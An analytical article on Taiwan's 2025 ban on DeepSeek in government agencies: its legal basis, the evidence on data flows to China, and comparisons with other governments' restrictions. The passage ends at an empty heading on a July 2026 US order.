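# Taiwan's 2025 ban on DeepSeek in government agencies and its security rationale

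## What did Taiwan ban, and what gives the ban legal force?

On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which oversees cyber security in the public sector, told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use the artificial intelligence (AI) products of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The premier confirmed the ban on 3 February. At first, its legal basis was a set of administrative principles from 2019. Since 1 December 2025, a statute, the amended Cyber Security Management Act, has forbidden government agencies to download, install or use any product that the ministry has classed as harmful to national cyber security. Most private firms and all private citizens may still use DeepSeek.

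### DeepSeek and the ways of using it

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese investment fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in July 2023. In January 2025 the company released R1, a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and code. DeepSeek claimed that R1 equalled the leading American models for a fraction of the investment, according to Chin in *Government agencies banned from using DeepSeek, digital ministry says*. 許 considers the model's open release its distinctive feature, which lets DeepSeek draw developers worldwide into its work, in *巨龍的新演算法* ("The Dragon's New Algorithm"), an article in the bimonthly magazine of Taiwan's Investigation Bureau.

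That open release complicates any ban. Most people use DeepSeek as a hosted service, through an app, a website or a programming interface, and whatever they type goes to the operator's servers. But DeepSeek also published R1's open weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a sufficiently powerful computer can download these and run the model on machines they control, without sending any data to DeepSeek. A rule against "DeepSeek" can therefore target the service that sends data to servers in China, the software itself, or both, and the Taiwanese rules do not always distinguish between them.

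Taiwan was wary of Chinese technology long before R1. In its report on the ministry's decision, the Taipei Times (2025) noted that Beijing claims sovereignty over the island and backs the claim with military and political threats. Legislators of the governing Democratic Progressive Party said that Chinese equipment might contain spyware and backdoors, and that Taiwan should move faster than other countries because Beijing threatens it more.

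### The statement of 31 January 2025 and what followed

The ministry published its decision under the headline *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, but the first paragraph is milder and could be read as strong advice. It describes a "special warning" that advises agencies and critical infrastructure operators to "restrict" their use of DeepSeek's AI products. The ministry named no particular version of the model, so the measure was not limited to R1.

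The ministry gave two reasons. The first was a general rule in the generative AI guidelines of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, which bar officials from entering confidential information, personal data or anything else not cleared for publication into any such system, whatever its country of origin. The second was specific to DeepSeek. The ministry wrote that because DeepSeek is a Chinese product, there were concerns about cross-border data transmission and leaks, and it therefore classified DeepSeek as a product that endangers national cyber security. The ministry cited no test of the software and no incident, and it made the classification before it had an evaluation of its own to rely on. Whether the concern about data is justified is a separate question.

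The measure covered central and local government agencies, public schools, state-owned enterprises, administrative corporations (public bodies with their own legal personality) and public venues that agencies run or contract out. It covered critical infrastructure providers and government-funded foundations indirectly, through the ministries that supervise them. It did not apply to ordinary companies or citizens. The Taipei Times (2025) reported on 4 February that Lee Yen-hsiu, a legislator from the opposition Chinese Nationalist Party, criticised the ministry for not explaining how it would enforce the measure. She also objected that the 2019 principles were so broad that they could hamper academic research and students' learning.

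Premier Cho Jung-tai announced at a cabinet meeting on 3 February that all government agencies were barred from using DeepSeek, which settled the doubt about wording, at least for the agencies. Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan bans govt departments from using DeepSeek* (2025) described the announcement as a toughening of the previous week's language. Cho also widened the grounds from the uploading of data to China to include ideological censorship, bias and possible copyright breaches in DeepSeek's training data.

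Cho's government let public universities and research institutes use DeepSeek for research if they obtained approval, and Wu Cheng-wen, the minister in charge of science policy, advised them to download the model and run it offline on single computers that held no personal data, according to TVBS News' *Premier Cho cites security risks in AI service ban* (2025). They still needed approval to run it this way.

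On 6 February the Executive Yuan met again about DeepSeek and called for strict precautions. Chuang and Ke's *Taiwan extends cybersecurity shield to critical infrastructures after DeepSeek AI ban* presented the meeting as extending the government's protection to critical infrastructure, although the ministry's original statement had already included those operators. On 10 February the minister of digital affairs, Huang Yen-nun, said the ban would stay in place while his ministry evaluated the model. He had the National Institute of Cyber Security, a government research body, check it for vulnerabilities and misinformation. According to TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025), one of his deputies said the security evaluation was meant to ensure that data processed by DeepSeek was not sent back to its servers. Huang also warned employees against typing sensitive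 data into any cloud-based model, including ChatGPT.

By March the institute had found, in general terms, that DeepSeek was less secure than other models, and had observed its apps connecting to servers in China. The Taipei Times (2025) reported on 13 March that Huang nevertheless declined to extend the ban to the private sector because there was not yet enough evidence that the software violated the Personal Data Protection Act. The government thus required evidence of a breach of the law before restricting private users, although Chinese origin and a plausible risk had been enough to ban the software in its own agencies. The difference is defensible, since a government may choose its own tools more freely than those of its citizens, but it means we can infer little from the agency ban about what the evaluation had established.

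### The rules that applied in January 2025

The Ministry of Digital Affairs relied on its *各機關對危害國家資通安全產品限制使用原則* (2019), which it calls the "Principles on Restricting the Use of Products That Endanger National Cyber Security" in its English statement. The principles date from 18 April 2019, and the ministry amended them on 28 November 2022.

Under the amended principles, the ministry approves a list of manufacturers and products that agencies may not buy or use. Before approving the list, it gathers the views of the agencies concerned and weighs national security, intelligence shared by other countries, potential risks and likely impact. The ministry must review the list regularly, and agencies have two months from its issue to stop using any listed products they already own. In its January statement, the ministry classified DeepSeek as a dangerous product, but it mentioned neither the list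 nor an assessment of these factors.

An agency can obtain an exception if its work requires the product and no alternative exists. Its chief information security officer must approve the request, followed by the corresponding officers of its superior agencies and finally the ministry. Only designated people in a designated area may use the product, and the agency must destroy it once the reason for buying it no longer applies. A public university could make a good case under this test for studying R1 itself, but it would struggle to justify using R1 just as a capable assistant, since other models could do that work.

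The principles were less strict for critical infrastructure than the ministry suggested. It wrote in January that supervising authorities must ensure that providers adhere to the restrictions, but the seventh principle requires those authorities only to see that providers and government-funded foundations handle such matters "with reference to" (參考) the principles. A privately owned telecommunications company therefore had much weaker obligations than a ministry or a state-owned enterprise. The principles also contain no penalties.

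A second, blunter rule came in a letter of 18 December 2020, in which the Secretary-General of the Executive Yuan instructed that government agencies may not use information and communication products of mainland brands. The substance of the letter appears in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *危害國家資通安全產品審查辦法總說明*, the explanatory notes to the regulations of December 2025. The rule depends only on the maker's origin and doesn't require agencies to weigh risks and impact. If an AI service counts as such a product, the letter had already barred agencies from using DeepSeek before R1 existed. The ministry did not cite the letter on 31 January, though the first reason it listed was that DeepSeek was Chinese.

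### The Act as amended in 2025

The legislature wrote the prohibition into law on 29 August 2025, when it passed a revised Cyber Security Management Act. The president promulgated the Act on 24 September and the Executive Yuan brought it into force on 1 December, according to the legislative history in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *資通安全管理法* (2025), the Chinese version of the Act.

The ban's legal force depends on how Article 3(11) of the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cyber Security Management Act* (2025) defines products harmful to national cyber security. In the English version, these are information and communication systems, services or products that the ministry, as the competent authority, has determined to pose "a direct or indirect risk of harm" to national cyber security, with effects on government operations or social stability. The threshold is low, because an indirect risk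 is enough and no harm need have occurred. The definition covers services as well as products, so a chatbot on a website fits.

Some of Premier Cho's reasons fit the legal definition of cyber security less well. Article 3(3) defines it as protection against unauthorised access, disclosure, alteration and similar threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Data flowing to servers in China bears on confidentiality. Copyright violations in the training data don't fit the definition, and political censorship in a model's answers fits only if the definition is read generously.

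The definition of harmful products in Article 3(11) does not mention China either. Yet Kuo and Liu (2025), in *Amended cyber security law tightens supervision, raises breach fines*, reported for Taiwan's Central News Agency that the amendments define harmful products as those supplied by "enemy forces" or groups under their control, terms taken from the National Security Act and the Anti-Infiltration Act. The Taipei Times printed the same sentence, so it is not independent confirmation. These words appear in neither the Chinese nor the English text of the article. They may have come from a draft or from explanations given during the debate, in which naming China was a point of dispute, but the reporters give no source for them. The enacted text is what has legal force, and it allows an American or Taiwanese product to be declared harmful just as a Chinese one could be.

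Article 11 prohibits government agencies from downloading, installing or using harmful products. A second paragraph repeats this for equipment that agencies issue to staff for official work. Neither paragraph mentions officials' personal phones. Because the article covers downloading and installing as well as use, it also applies to local deployment, so an agency would need permission even to run a prohibited model on an isolated computer. The exception is similar to the one in the 2019 principles. The agency must show that it has an official need and no alternative, obtain consent from its own chief information security officer and that of the agency it reports to, and apply to the ministry, which decides case by case.

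The statutory ban does not bind military and intelligence bodies, which hold the most sensitive data, because Article 3(5) excludes them from the definition of a government agency. Any prohibition for them has to come from other rules.

Under Article 27, the authority that supervises a sector "may restrict or prohibit" the use of harmful products by what the Act calls specific non-government agencies: critical infrastructure providers, state-owned enterprises, certain foundations and other bodies under government control. The authority drafts the measures itself and files them with the ministry. A bank regulator and an energy regulator could therefore reach different decisions about the same model. The 2019 principles bound state-owned enterprises directly, along with ministries and public schools, but under the Act alone these enterprises are subject to a ban only if their supervising authority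 imposes one.

The penalties are weaker than the word "prohibited" suggests. Under Article 28, civil servants who fail to comply with the Act face disciplinary measures in proportion to the gravity of the case. Employees of specific non-government agencies face discipline from their own employer, and only if the matter is serious. Fines come in the next three articles:

| Article | Conduct | Fine (New Taiwan dollars) |
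|---|---|---|
| 29 | Failure of a specific non-government agency to report a cyber security incident | 300,000 to 10 million |
| 30 | Failure to correct specified defects in security plans, reports or incident procedures by the deadline | 100,000 to 5 million |
| 31 | Evading, obstructing or refusing an investigation of a major incident | 100,000 to 1 million |

None of these provisions refers to Article 11 or Article 27, so using a harmful product is not in itself punishable by a fine. A fine may still be possible under Article 30, which also covers failure to implement a required cyber security maintenance plan. If a provider's plan banned DeepSeek, persistent use could count as such a failure, depending on the plan and the regulator. For an ordinary government office, the practical sanction is disciplinary action.

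### The review regulations and the shortcut for mainland brands

Article 11 leaves the procedure for identifying harmful products to secondary legislation. The Ministry of Digital Affairs issued these review regulations, *危害國家資通安全產品審查辦法* (2025), on 19 December 2025, with retroactive effect from 1 December. The ministry's *資通安全網路月報* (2025), the cyber security agency's monthly bulletin, confirms both dates. Lin Yi-jing signed the regulations as minister. In February, as deputy minister, he had warned of data theft and biased content in DeepSeek.

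A review begins when an agency reports a product it suspects, through its superior body if it has one. Under Article 3, the ministry then assesses the risk by considering how using the product would affect national cyber security and how it might affect national interests, government operations or social stability. Under Article 4, it examines the product's bill of materials (a list of its components) or the software equivalent. It may consult companies and outside experts. If it calls a meeting, it invites the National Security Council, the National Security Bureau (Taiwan's main intelligence agency) and several ministries. If it concludes that the product is harmful, it notifies government agencies, which must check their systems and remove the product or stop using it at once, unless they qualify for the exception.

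Article 4 allows the ministry to skip the assessment for mainland Chinese brands and circulate the warning directly. The explanatory notes justify this by citing the letter of December 2020, so the older instruction still has effect under the new system. The ministry may still assess a Chinese product on its merits, but it does not have to. This is in some tension with the Act, which requires a determination that a product poses a risk, because the ministry can rely on the maker's nationality instead of evidence for that determination.

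The notes define a mainland-brand product as one from a firm or other organisation registered under the law of the mainland area, even if the firm manufactures it elsewhere or passes itself off as foreign. A product from a non-mainland company does not count merely because some of its components were made on the mainland. DeepSeek's own app and published weights clearly count, because the company behind them is a mainland one. The status of a Taiwanese company's software that contains DeepSeek's weights is less clear, and the notes give no example of this kind. If the weights count as a component, the software is not a mainland brand and has to go through the ordinary review, where the weights should appear on the software list.

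The Ministry of Digital Affairs has since described the category more broadly. In an April 2026 report to the legislature, it said that the harmful products in Article 11 include information and communication products of mainland, Hong Kong and Macau brands. The notes to the regulations mention only firms registered under mainland law, and Article 3(11) mentions no place.

This also makes a gap in the transition to the new rules less important. Article 9 of the regulations preserves exceptions that agencies obtained under the 2019 principles, but no article preserves earlier classifications, such as DeepSeek's. The ministry can use the shortcut for DeepSeek, though it might have to start again with a full review for a product from outside China.

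The ban also covers other Chinese models as a group. In November 2025 the National Security Bureau published an inspection of five AI tools, DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao, and reported security risks and biased content in all of them, according to the Taipei Times (2025) of 17 November. Three days later Deputy Minister of Digital Affairs Isabel Hou told a legislative committee that all government agencies were prohibited from using AI applications developed in China. The ministry's April 2026 report also refers to brands by origin in its passage on Article 11 and names no model. When a legislator asked whether Taiwan would go further and ban such models generally, as some countries had done, Hou replied that this was "an option to be considered within the scope of legal authority", according to the Taipei Times (2025) of 20 November.

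## Does using DeepSeek expose government data to Beijing?

The Ministry of Digital Affairs made its security case in one sentence: DeepSeek is a Chinese product, so there are concerns about cross-border data transmission and leaks. Most of the reasoning between that sentence and a ban is unstated. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. Officials who use DeepSeek send data to servers in China.
2. The Chinese state can obtain data held there.
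3. It has reason to use such data against Taiwan.
4. Taiwanese agencies cannot supervise what happens to the data once it has left.
5. A rule milder than a ban would not be enough.

There is strong evidence that using DeepSeek's hosted service sends data to China. The argument that the Chinese state can and would exploit that data is based on law and motive. The claim that only a ban is sufficient is the easiest of the three to dispute.

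### Where the data goes

DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy, last updated on 10 February 2026, that "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data" in China. The policy does not cover applications that other developers build on DeepSeek's programming interface. An official could therefore use a Taiwanese company's chatbot and send text to DeepSeek without seeing these terms.

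South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, examined what DeepSeek did with users' data. The company's apps disappeared from the Korean app stores on 15 February 2025, a pause that Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) attributed to talks with the authorities over privacy. The commission announced its findings on 24 April. In the month before the pause, DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The commission estimated that this affected 1.5 million users, but that figure is exactly 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, so it probably counts regular users many times.

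The important finding for a government agency is that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek told the commission that it used the company's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required users' entire prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

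Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT and other models also transfer data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or obtain their permission (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). The breach therefore concerned notice and consent, and would have been the same whichever country received the data. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had revised its policy and published it in Korean (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

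NowSecure (2025), which sells app testing, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and found that it sent some registration and device data without encryption, because its developers had switched off the Apple safeguard that normally prevents this. The app encrypted other data with Triple DES, an outdated algorithm, using a key written into the app, where anyone who inspects the code can find it. Information technology staff confirmed that the Android app also sent data without encryption, according to the University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses*.

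These flaws expose users' data to anyone who controls a network it passes through. That could include criminals as well as Chinese hackers such as the Salt Typhoon group, whose breach of American internet providers NowSecure cited. The unencrypted requests NowSecure described contained device details, such as language settings, rather than prompts.

NowSecure also saw the app contact ByteDance's cloud platform. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that NowSecure could not tell whether ByteDance was only renting out its infrastructure or also receiving the data. One of the platform's domains led to a US server on an American telecommunications company's network, so an agency that blocked only Chinese internet addresses would not have blocked that connection.

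For *A Deep Peek at DeepSeek*, SecurityScorecard researchers decompiled version 1.0.8 of the Android app and then ran it on an emulated phone. They traced the same domain to networks belonging to Chinese state-owned carriers. They also found weak encryption, ByteDance code and a mechanism that closes the app when it detects inspection tools, but concluded that the app stayed within its permissions and did nothing overtly malicious. They listed keystroke patterns among the data the app collects, based on its privacy policy. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that DeepSeek later told the Korean regulator it had never collected such data and had written the clause while still designing the service.

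The most serious lapse was an exposed database, not a flaw in the apps. In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, searched DeepSeek's public-facing systems and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, including readable chats and secret keys. Wiz listed the contents but went no further, and alerted DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database. It is unknown whether anyone else had already copied the chats. Any competent intruder could have obtained an official's prompts that month, without Beijing using Chinese law to demand them.

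### The National Security Bureau's inspection

Taiwan's own published evidence came ten months after the ban. The National Security Bureau inspected five Chinese AI apps jointly with the Ministry of Justice's Investigation Bureau, according to Focus Taiwan (2025), and released the results on 16 November 2025. The inspectors used version 4.0 of the Ministry of Digital Affairs' basic security testing standard for mobile applications. They checked 15 indicators in five categories: collection of personal data, excessive permissions, data transmission and sharing, extraction of system information, and access to biometric data. The Taipei Times gave the number of indicators that each app failed:

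| App | Indicators failed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Tongyi | 11 |
| Doubao | 10 |
| Yuanbao | 10 |
| Yiyan | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 |

Common faults included requesting location data, collecting screenshots and forcing users to accept unreasonable privacy terms. In the second half of the inspection, the bureau examined text generated by the models and found propaganda favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, historical bias and disinformation, the Taipei Times reported. Those findings matter to an agency that might publish or rely on the output, but they have no bearing on whether its data leaks.

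The bureau named no app from outside China, so the scores lack a baseline. Eight failures may be about the same as ChatGPT or Gemini would score on the same test, or far worse. Some of the behaviour is certainly common. NowSecure remarked that many apps collect device data the way DeepSeek's does. The bureau's July 2025 inspection of Chinese social media apps, described in the Taipei Times, also used 15 indicators and covered only Chinese products. Running two or three American apps through the same procedure would have taken little extra work and would have shown agencies whether Chinese apps are unusually intrusive. As it stands, the inspection of DeepSeek and four other Chinese apps supports a warning about all five and ranks DeepSeek the least bad.

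### What the Chinese state can obtain

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, and the law most often cited against Chinese companies like it is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). In an English translation, Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Under Article 16, their officers may examine or retrieve relevant files if they have the proper documents. Anyone who obstructs them faces up to fifteen days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

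Analysts disagree about how much of China's National Intelligence Law was new and how far it extends. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, saw a shift "from defense to offense" that created open-ended obligations. The law codifies existing practice but also adds significant new principles, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag* ("China's Intelligence Law"), a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, argues that the law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens. But she interprets its reach broadly. The drafters replaced a list of bodies with the word "organisations", apparently to leave none out, and she thinks a Chinese parent company could be required to instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate.

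The text can also be read more narrowly. Article 7 requires cooperation only "in accordance with the law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of organisations. A company could use those provisions to defend a refusal if it had access to an independent court. Carlsson argues that Chinese companies don't, because the legal system is part of the party-state, and that refusing would be difficult whatever the law's wording. If she is right, the exact meaning of Article 7 matters less than its critics and defenders suppose. The argument about subsidiaries abroad matters even less here, since DeepSeek is a Chinese company that keeps its data in China.

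Beijing rejects the accusation. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* (2025) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about the Korean findings, said Beijing had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This does not rule out demands made under the National Intelligence Law, which would be legal under Chinese law. Guo also spoke only of collecting and storing data, while Taiwan is worried about who may read it afterwards.

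Some of the evidence that DeepSeek exposes data to Beijing is weaker than its proponents suggest. In April 2025 a US House committee alleged that DeepSeek sends Americans' data directly to the Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, Radio Free Asia reported. China Mobile is state-owned, so the connection gives the state a possible route to the data, but it does not establish that anyone has used it. DeepSeek's policy allows it to share personal data with public authorities, but so do the policies of most Western technology companies. In July 2026 China's internet regulator announced enforcement results involving DeepSeek and several other firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026). This suggests that the state has power over the company, though the campaign concerned data security and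 harmful content rather than intelligence.

Investigators have shown that DeepSeek sends data to China, passed prompts to another Chinese company, and left a database open. Neither the Korean regulator nor the security companies reported a case of an intelligence officer reading a Taiwanese official's prompts or acting on them. This is weak evidence of safety, because an American app tester could not detect an agency copying files from a server in Hangzhou. Still, the ban was not a response to known espionage through DeepSeek, and the ministry did not describe it as one.

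### Motive and supervision

Motive is the easiest premise to establish. Article 2 of China's intelligence law lists "unity and territorial integrity" among the interests that intelligence work protects, and Beijing counts Taiwan as part of its territory, so information about Taiwan's government falls within the declared purpose of the Chinese services. Most of what civil servants type into a chatbot would be worthless to the services, but they would not need to know in advance which parts were valuable.

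South Korea has shown that a foreign regulator can supervise DeepSeek's data transfers to some extent. Its regulator obtained documents on the transfers, had DeepSeek stop sending prompts to Volcano Engine, and planned at least two follow-up reviews. European regulators obtained less from the company. DeepSeek at first maintained that European Union law did not apply to it, and appointed a representative there only in late May 2025, according to *DeepSeek and the China data question* by Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes. Christakis adds that the company has disclosed nothing about possible access by Chinese authorities under national security laws.

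A privacy regulator can supervise DeepSeek's commercial conduct when the company wants access to its market, but it cannot inspect requests from Chinese intelligence, which DeepSeek would have to keep secret. Taiwan also has less bargaining power than South Korea because Beijing does not recognise its government. The ban's premise that using DeepSeek exposes government data to Beijing holds for access by Chinese intelligence, which is the kind that worries Taipei.

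### Would a milder rule be enough?

Taiwan already had a milder rule in the Executive Yuan's guidelines, which bar officials from giving unpublished information to any generative AI or asking it about classified business. If every official obeyed, DeepSeek would receive only text the government was willing to publish. The justification for a ban must therefore rest on risks that the guidelines don't prevent.

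The guidelines depend on an official's judgement each time, which leaves room for human error. People paste in a whole email chain when they meant to paste one paragraph, or misjudge whether a draft is confidential. A ban prevents these mistakes if agencies enforce it by blocking the app and website.

Permitted questions can also be revealing when read together. Suppose ten people in one transport office ask about pier loads, dredging contractors and land prices in one county. None of the questions is confidential, but together they suggest an unannounced government port project. Guidelines that apply to each entry separately cannot prevent this.

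Users also cannot control what the app transmits by itself. NowSecure illustrated how this data could identify targets with an example of two users who type the same question about the elements used in nanoparticles. The data from one device suggests that its user is a student. The other user has a new iPad on FirstNet, the network for American emergency services, and looks like a target for espionage. NowSecure conceded that the example was contrived, but the South Korean regulator confirmed that DeepSeek sent device and network information along with prompts.

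All of these risks exist with ChatGPT too, which is why the digital minister's warning in February 2025 covered every cloud-based model. They are an argument for banning DeepSeek in particular only because it would store the logs of an office's mistakes and habits where a hostile government can demand them.

The ministry could have chosen a milder rule, such as allowing the app only for public information on separate devices. That would have hidden some of the device data, but it would have required constant checking, and officials would have gained little because other chatbots do the same work. For the hosted service, I find no milder rule that is clearly better than the ban.

 

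Concern about data reaching Beijing does not justify banning every way of running DeepSeek, because a rule limiting where agencies run the model would be milder than a ban and would stop the same flow of data.

### One document, three deployments

Suppose an official wants DeepSeek to summarize a ministry's unpublished draft tender for network equipment, which contains a price ceiling and technical requirements. The guidelines prohibit this, so it would happen only if the official broke them or misjudged the document.

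| Premise | DeepSeek's app | Same model, non-Chinese cloud | Weights on an offline ministry server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Holds | Fails if the host keeps the data elsewhere | Fails |
| The Chinese state can obtain it | Holds as a matter of law and power | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Beijing has a motive | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The agency cannot supervise the outflow | Holds | Holds in part | Fails, as there is no outflow |
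| A milder rule would not be enough | Plausible | Fails | Fails |

If a ministry official enters a draft into the DeepSeek app, the text goes to DeepSeek's servers in China. Chinese intelligence could demand the draft and learn which equipment the ministry plans to install, which would help anyone planning to break into its network later. The ministry would have no way of knowing that this had happened.

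If the official uses a copy of the model hosted by a company such as Microsoft, the draft goes to that company and DeepSeek receives nothing. The text may still leave Taiwan, but for a jurisdiction other than China. Some exposure to Beijing could remain if the host has operations in China. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US government body, warns that Chinese laws give the state wider grounds for access to data that American firms hold in China, and may compel those firms' Chinese employees to assist its intelligence work. A contract that fixes the location of the servers and limits which staff can access them would address most of this exposure. The remaining risk is the ordinary one of trusting a cloud provider, which the ministry would also run with an American model.

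When DeepSeek runs on an offline server, a draft entered into it never leaves the building. Christakis accepts that local deployment removes both the flow of data to China and the reliance on DeepSeek's own security. Beijing would have the same motive to obtain the data, but there would be no copy in China for it to demand. The ministry's argument about data transmission therefore does not support banning local deployment. That part of the ban would have to be justified by risks in the model itself. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security relied on such risks when it advised companies against the downloadable version in its *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* ("Security Test Report on the DeepSeek AI Offline Model").

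## What have other governments restricted, and for what reasons?

Most governments that restricted DeepSeek banned it only from their own devices. The data-protection authorities of Italy and Berlin acted against the service offered to the public. The United States federal government acted late, but its July 2026 order applies more broadly than the others to software made by other companies. Almost every authority cited the flow of data to China, but few addressed agencies that run the model themselves and so send no data there.

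| Government | Date | Who is bound | What is covered | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, finance ministry | 29 January 2025 | Ministry staff | AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices | Confidentiality of government data |
| Italy, data-protection authority | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek | Processing of Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about data handling |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Public sector; critical infrastructure indirectly | DeepSeek's AI products | Chinese origin, data transmission, leaks |
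| Texas | 31 January 2025 | Users of state-issued devices | DeepSeek and several Chinese social media apps | Data harvesting for Beijing |
| Japan, privacy commission | 3 February 2025 | Nobody (public notice) | DeepSeek's hosted service | Storage in China under Chinese law |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Federal government entities | DeepSeek products, apps and web services | Unacceptable security risk |
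| South Korea, three ministries | February 2025 | Ministry staff | Access from government computers | Data collection, possible leaks |
| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | State employees and contractors; anyone on state wireless networks | DeepSeek's applications | Security flaws, Chinese access to data |
| Berlin, data-protection commissioner | 27 June 2025 | Apple and Google, which had to review the complaint | The app in German stores | Unlawful transfers to China |
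| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | State administration | DeepSeek's products and services | Weak data protection, Chinese law |
| United States, Department of Homeland Security | 24 July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek, its affiliates and third-party products developed with it | Chinese access to data, possible malware |

### Orders that protect the public's data

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found the reply wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered the Hangzhou and Beijing companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The order applied to DeepSeek and did not make it an offence for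 Italians to use the chatbot. It also did not cover people running the model on their own computers, since DeepSeek would not be processing their data.

In Germany, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to DeepSeek's transfer of personal data to China, citing Article 46 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. A company that sends personal data to a country without an EU finding of adequate protection must provide its own safeguards, and China has no such finding. In May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to meet the conditions, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from German stores. It did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. This allowed her to seek the app's removal without ordering it herself, because the Act required both companies to examine her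 report and decide on it.

European law requires the company exporting data to show that it remains protected, so neither regulator had to prove that Chinese intelligence had read anything. Uncertainty about what Chinese officials can obtain counts against DeepSeek. A security ministry reaches a similar result by treating an uncertain risk as too high for its own offices, but it can't extend that judgement to private users as easily. South Korea's privacy regulator also acted for the public, and the app returned there after DeepSeek changed its practices.

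### Bans on government devices

On 4 February 2025 the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, Stephanie Foster, directed federal entities to find and remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services and to prevent their reinstallation. She used a power under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's general security rules. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called the approach "country-agnostic", and the framework can be used against a product from any country. But Foster's reasons included the risk that a foreign government could demand users' data, which depends heavily on where a company is based.

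South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to DeepSeek from government computers the same month, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The ministries cited data collection and possible leaks. Each made its own decision before the country's privacy regulator had published its findings.

The Czech cabinet banned DeepSeek across the state administration on 9 July 2025, after a formal warning from the country's cyber security agency, NÚKIB. The agency objected to the app's handling of data and to the legal and political environment in China. Its warning exempted DeepSeek's open models if their code was fully open to inspection and they ran locally without contacting the company's servers. This approach fits the evidence about data better than Taiwan's rule does, because the exemption covers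 only models that send no data to DeepSeek.

In the United States, individual agencies and states acted first. On 24 January 2025, a week before Taiwan's ban, the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, citing the model's origin. Governors or their officials led the response in Texas, New York and Virginia, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to bar DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

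The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* bars state employees and contractors from downloading or using DeepSeek's applications on equipment that the state owns or leases. It also bars anyone, including visitors with private phones, from doing so over the state's wireless networks. Employees had until 12 February, the day after the governor signed the order, to delete the apps. The stated reasons included possible access by the Chinese government, unencrypted transmission and a failure to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. Only the first of these reasons depends on China. Because the order refers to applications "developed by DeepSeek", an office could arguably run the published weights in another company's software without breaching it.

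A Senate proposal (Congress Docket, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*) would have extended this approach to the federal executive. It covered the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer or a company High-Flyer owns, and gave the president's budget office 60 days to write removal standards. In the meantime, agencies decided for themselves, and the Department of Commerce was among those that blocked DeepSeek (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). In December 2025, Congress passed a law aimed at DeepSeek in the national security systems of the intelligence services, but civilian agencies still had no common rule.

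### Governments that stopped at guidance

On 29 January 2025, India's finance ministry advised its staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices. The ministry was concerned about confidentiality and did not distinguish between American and Chinese servers. A day later, the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would address privacy concerns by hosting DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

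Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission published a notice on 3 February telling the public that DeepSeek stores data in China, subject to Chinese law, but it did not prohibit using the service. A warning may be enough for private users, since someone asking for a recipe has little reason to worry about Chinese intelligence. But a government office has to consider what all its staff might type, and a warning leaves each of them to decide what is safe to enter.

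### The US order of July 2026

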